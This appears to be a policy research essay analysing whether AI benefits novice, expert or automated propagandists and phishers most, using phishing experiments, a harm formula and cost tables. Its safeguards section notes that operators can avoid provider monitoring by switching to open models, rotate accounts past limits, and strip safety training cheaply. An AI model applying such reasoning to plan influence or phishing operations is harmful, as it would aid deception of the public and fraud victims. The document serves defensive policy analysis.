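Researchers who worked on the 2023 report have since described different ways AI could help propagandists. In a 2024 policy brief on their propaganda experiment, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues wrote that keeping a person involved could produce particularly effective propaganda, though their best result came from choosing articles with hindsight. They also suggested that propagandists could use the time AI saves to build fake accounts and websites. Renée DiResta told Lawfare that she and her colleagues on the 2023 report had expected models to spare operators from plagiarising and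 from giving themselves away with the wrong slang. In that case, the model replaces an expert in the language and the community.

In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) compared the 2023 forecasts with operations documented by their company, Graphika, and others. AI had made campaigns faster and larger, but the content was still poor and few real people engaged with it. They think AI has lowered the standard of this work and blurred the line between professionals and amateurs, which is nearly the opposite of what the expert argument would lead us to expect.

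However, their cases are operations that researchers caught, and skilled teams may be harder to catch. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* describes operations adapting to stand out from low-quality AI content and avoid detection. It is based on pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The company provides the full report only on request, so its conclusions are hard to check.

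### How the premises hold up

The experiments offer little support for the first premise. Political professionals barely beat chance at predicting which messages persuade, and professional writers who revised ChatGPT's advertisements made them worse. Practitioners did forecast the effects of pro-democracy interventions better than the public, but those interventions probably differed from one another much more than competent drafts from one model do.

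There is better evidence that experts know things the model doesn't. The phishing researcher in Czybik and colleagues' experiment got more than twice as many clicks as an automated system, though that system used weak models. Political consultants arguing for their own side roughly matched GPT-4. But experts can often write such knowledge into instructions. For example, people supplied phishing rules in 2023 that an automated tool applied a year later. Experts keep an advantage mainly where their knowledge is private or differs from case to case.

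The third premise is the weakest for public propaganda. CSET noted in 2021 that GPT-3's faults, such as losing focus and taking extreme positions, mattered less in disinformation than elsewhere. When accounts linked to the Rybar network posted tweets generated from a single prompt, the tweets' view counts differed more than 2,000-fold, probably because of who posted them.

### Breaking harm into parts

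A rough formula shows how much the quality of the writing can matter:

harm = attempts × reach × effect per contact × persistence

Attempts are messages or conversations, and reach is the average number of people who see each one. Effect per contact is the average change in each person reached, measured in clicks, money or points of opinion. Persistence is the share of that effect still present when it matters. It is 1 for a payment made today, but was 0.14 five to ten months after AI changed people's opinions.

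Doubling any of these factors doubles the harm, so the ones that can change most matter most. In the two main phishing experiments, adding a reviewer multiplied the effect per contact by about 1.04, and replacing the AI with an expert multiplied it by about 2.3. Automation can multiply the number of attempts by 100 or more. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that exposure to online content also varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure.

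The factors affect one another. A second message to the same person usually adds less than the first, and a flood of messages may trigger a filter that cuts reach to almost nothing.

### Three actors

The table compares a novice with AI, an expert with AI, and an operator who supervises an automated system.

| | Novice with AI | Expert with AI | Operator of an automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
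| Attempts | Few | Few, if the expert handles each one | Very many |
| Reach | Mostly strangers, through new accounts | Sometimes trusted accounts and contacts | Many strangers, until filters or bans intervene |
| Effect per contact | That of AI alone, if the novice leaves the draft unchanged | Similar to AI alone, or higher with private knowledge | That of AI alone |
| Persistence | Little follow-up | Careful follow-up with a few people | Automatic follow-up with everyone |

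Suppose the expert sends 20 messages a day and the automated system sends 2,000 (both figures are hypothetical). In Heiding and colleagues' phishing experiment, the click rate was 56 per cent for the team and 54 per cent for AI alone. At those rates, the expert would get about 11 clicks a day and the system 1,080. Better writing couldn't close that gap, since the expert would get only 20 clicks even if every message worked.

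Twenty messages a day is slow, though. The reviewers in that experiment needed 2 minutes 41 seconds per email, so in eight hours they could handle about 179 emails and get about 100 clicks, still less than a tenth of the system's total.

Who gains most also depends on what each actor would achieve without AI. We assume that the novice and the mass mailer would send the generic email, which 12 per cent of recipients clicked on, and that the expert would get 54 per cent to click, as the experts in the experiment did.

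| Actor | Messages a day (invented) | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20 | 2.4 | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| Expert | 20 | 10.8 | 11.2 | 0.4 |
| Operator | 2,000 | 240 | 1,080 | 840 |

The expert gains least here because the table keeps the number of messages fixed. If each email takes 34 minutes to research and write by hand, an expert can send about 14 a day and get about 8 clicks. With AI, the same expert could send 179 and get about 100. Nearly all of that gain comes from sending more emails rather than from better writing.

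The size of each group matters too. On these figures, 1,000 novices would gain as much in total as 10 operators. An operator also doesn't have to be good at persuasion. One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, ran an automated fake-news operation. Anthropic also reports that one operator was building a course to teach others an AI workflow for influence operations.

An expert can also improve the automated system. If expert advice raised its success rate from 54 to 56 per cent, it would produce 40 more successes a day, compared with 0.4 more when the expert edits 20 messages by hand. So expertise may add the most harm when someone builds it once into a system that others can copy.

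### When the expert matters again

The ability to send many messages helps little when an attacker has only a few valuable targets. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, the automated system had a success rate of about 10 per cent and the phishing researcher about 24 per cent. If an attacker targets five people who respond independently, the chance of at least one success is 41 per cent at the lower rate and 75 per cent at the higher. Where a gap like that persists, an attacker with five targets has good reason to pay for an expert.

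Trust can also matter more than the number of messages sent. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and an insider writing to a colleague already has that advantage. But the insider may be a poor writer who gains a lot from the model, and so need not be an expert in persuasion to be a threat.

The same is true of access to accounts. A radio presenter or the owner of a popular channel already has an audience that a newcomer can't quickly build. An operator may also be able to hire such a person or pay for a single post, and have a model write the text.

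Avoiding detection is a stronger reason to involve a skilled person. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe sites that published articles with AI prompts still in them, and a network that hid its use of Chinese state television but left the broadcaster's logo on some images. An editor could have caught either mistake in seconds. But in the example, an expert who sends 20 messages a day would have to stay undetected about 96 times as long as the automated system to match its total. Caution is worthwhile mainly when exposure would ruin something valuable, such as a trusted outlet or a long-running intelligence operation.

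Finally, fraudsters still have to turn clicks into money. Suppose a skilled fraudster can hold 30 conversations a day. Eleven clicks would leave that person idle most of the time. With 1,080, they could pick the 30 most promising targets, though handling all 1,080 would take 36 such people. Automating the first step can therefore make skilled fraudsters more valuable, much as a chatbot that screened customers helped the best telephone sales agents most. How long this lasts depends on whether AI can also manage the later conversations. The dating-app company that Anthropic investigated had already automated most of its chats.

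### Is the text the bottleneck at all?

Some researchers think distribution and attention limit influence operations much more than writing does. If they're right, neither experts nor automated writers gain much from AI unless they can get people to read the result. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy mention a proposal to add distribution to the standard framework for analysing such operations, which covers actors, behaviour and content. OpenAI observes that malicious users typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and seldom stay on one platform. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?* adds that even if a model can write convincing text, not every propagandist has a strong economic reason to use it.

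This view fits most documented public propaganda, but low engagement is hard to interpret. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels that relied on AI voiceovers, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, although Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say it failed to attract genuine engagement. They also report minimal engagement with posts from CopyCop, a Russia-linked network that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, but a French government agency said the operation had become highly visible. Public data don't show how many people took in the message in either case.

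AI can also help with distribution by creating profiles and running accounts, or by freeing staff to do so. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues expect platforms to respond with stricter checks on who may use them. They also note that their AI needed a median of 14 minutes of a person's attention, which is hard to get from someone who isn't paid.

The view is least convincing where someone has to read what arrives. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators replied slightly less often to GPT-3's emails on some topics, with no detectable difference on others. An office that answers letters from the public already reads its mail, so a sender can influence it directly with text that takes little effort to produce, or simply use up the staff's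 time. Private messages and workplace email are similar, since the sender doesn't need a following.

### What follows for safeguards

If novices are the main concern, it makes sense to train models to refuse harmful requests and to enforce rules on their use. A novice can't easily write the message without the model's help and may not know which other model to try. These measures are much weaker against anyone who uses an open model, which people can download and run themselves. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* warns that removing such a model's safety training takes little expertise.

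Providers can counter automated systems by limiting the number of accounts and the volume of text per account. The system in the example would need 20 accounts if each were limited to 100 messages a day. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29, so such a limit works only if new accounts are expensive or hard to obtain. Bans have the same weakness. In a case unrelated to persuasion, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave researchers covert access to its models, and the operator was back within days.

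Operators can also switch to an open model, which limits how much a provider's monitoring can cost them. Suppose reviewers earn $10 an hour and check 100 posts an hour, and 90 per cent of a commercial model's posts are usable, compared with 75 per cent of an open model's. Each usable post then costs about 11 cents to review with the commercial model and 13 cents with the open one. The operator can therefore avoid even strict monitoring for about 2 cents per usable post, unless the open model's posts are also less effective.

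Platforms and email services can limit how many messages reach recipients. A filter that stopped 99 per cent of the automated messages in the example would cut the system's successes from 1,080 to about 11, the same as the expert's. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues also discuss requiring users to prove that they are human before posting. That would disrupt automated accounts, but a well-funded operator could hire people to pass the checks, and accounts that passed might seem more credible. Honest users would also lose some anonymity.

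They also propose that AI providers store outputs, so that platforms can ask whether a suspicious post came from a model and which user generated it. This could reveal a whole network from a few posts, but it wouldn't cover encrypted messages or models that operators run themselves.

If experts are the main concern, developers might monitor skilled users more closely, but that would be hard to do well. A fraudster who polishes a few messages a day looks much like a salesperson, marketer or translator. Suppose one in 10,000 professional users is malicious, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. Among a million such users, it would flag 90 malicious people and about 10,000 innocent ones. Skill is also becoming a poor clue, as Anthropic's investigators of cyberattacks say that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is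 behind it.

It is more practical to protect the people and channels a skilled attacker would want to use. A company can require staff to confirm payment requests by calling a number they already have, and require two people to approve large transfers. News sites can check that an unfamiliar contributor exists, and platforms can give extra protection to accounts with large followings. These measures work regardless of who or what wrote the message. In 2021, CSET similarly advised defenders to focus on fake accounts and other infrastructure instead of trying to establish who wrote the text.
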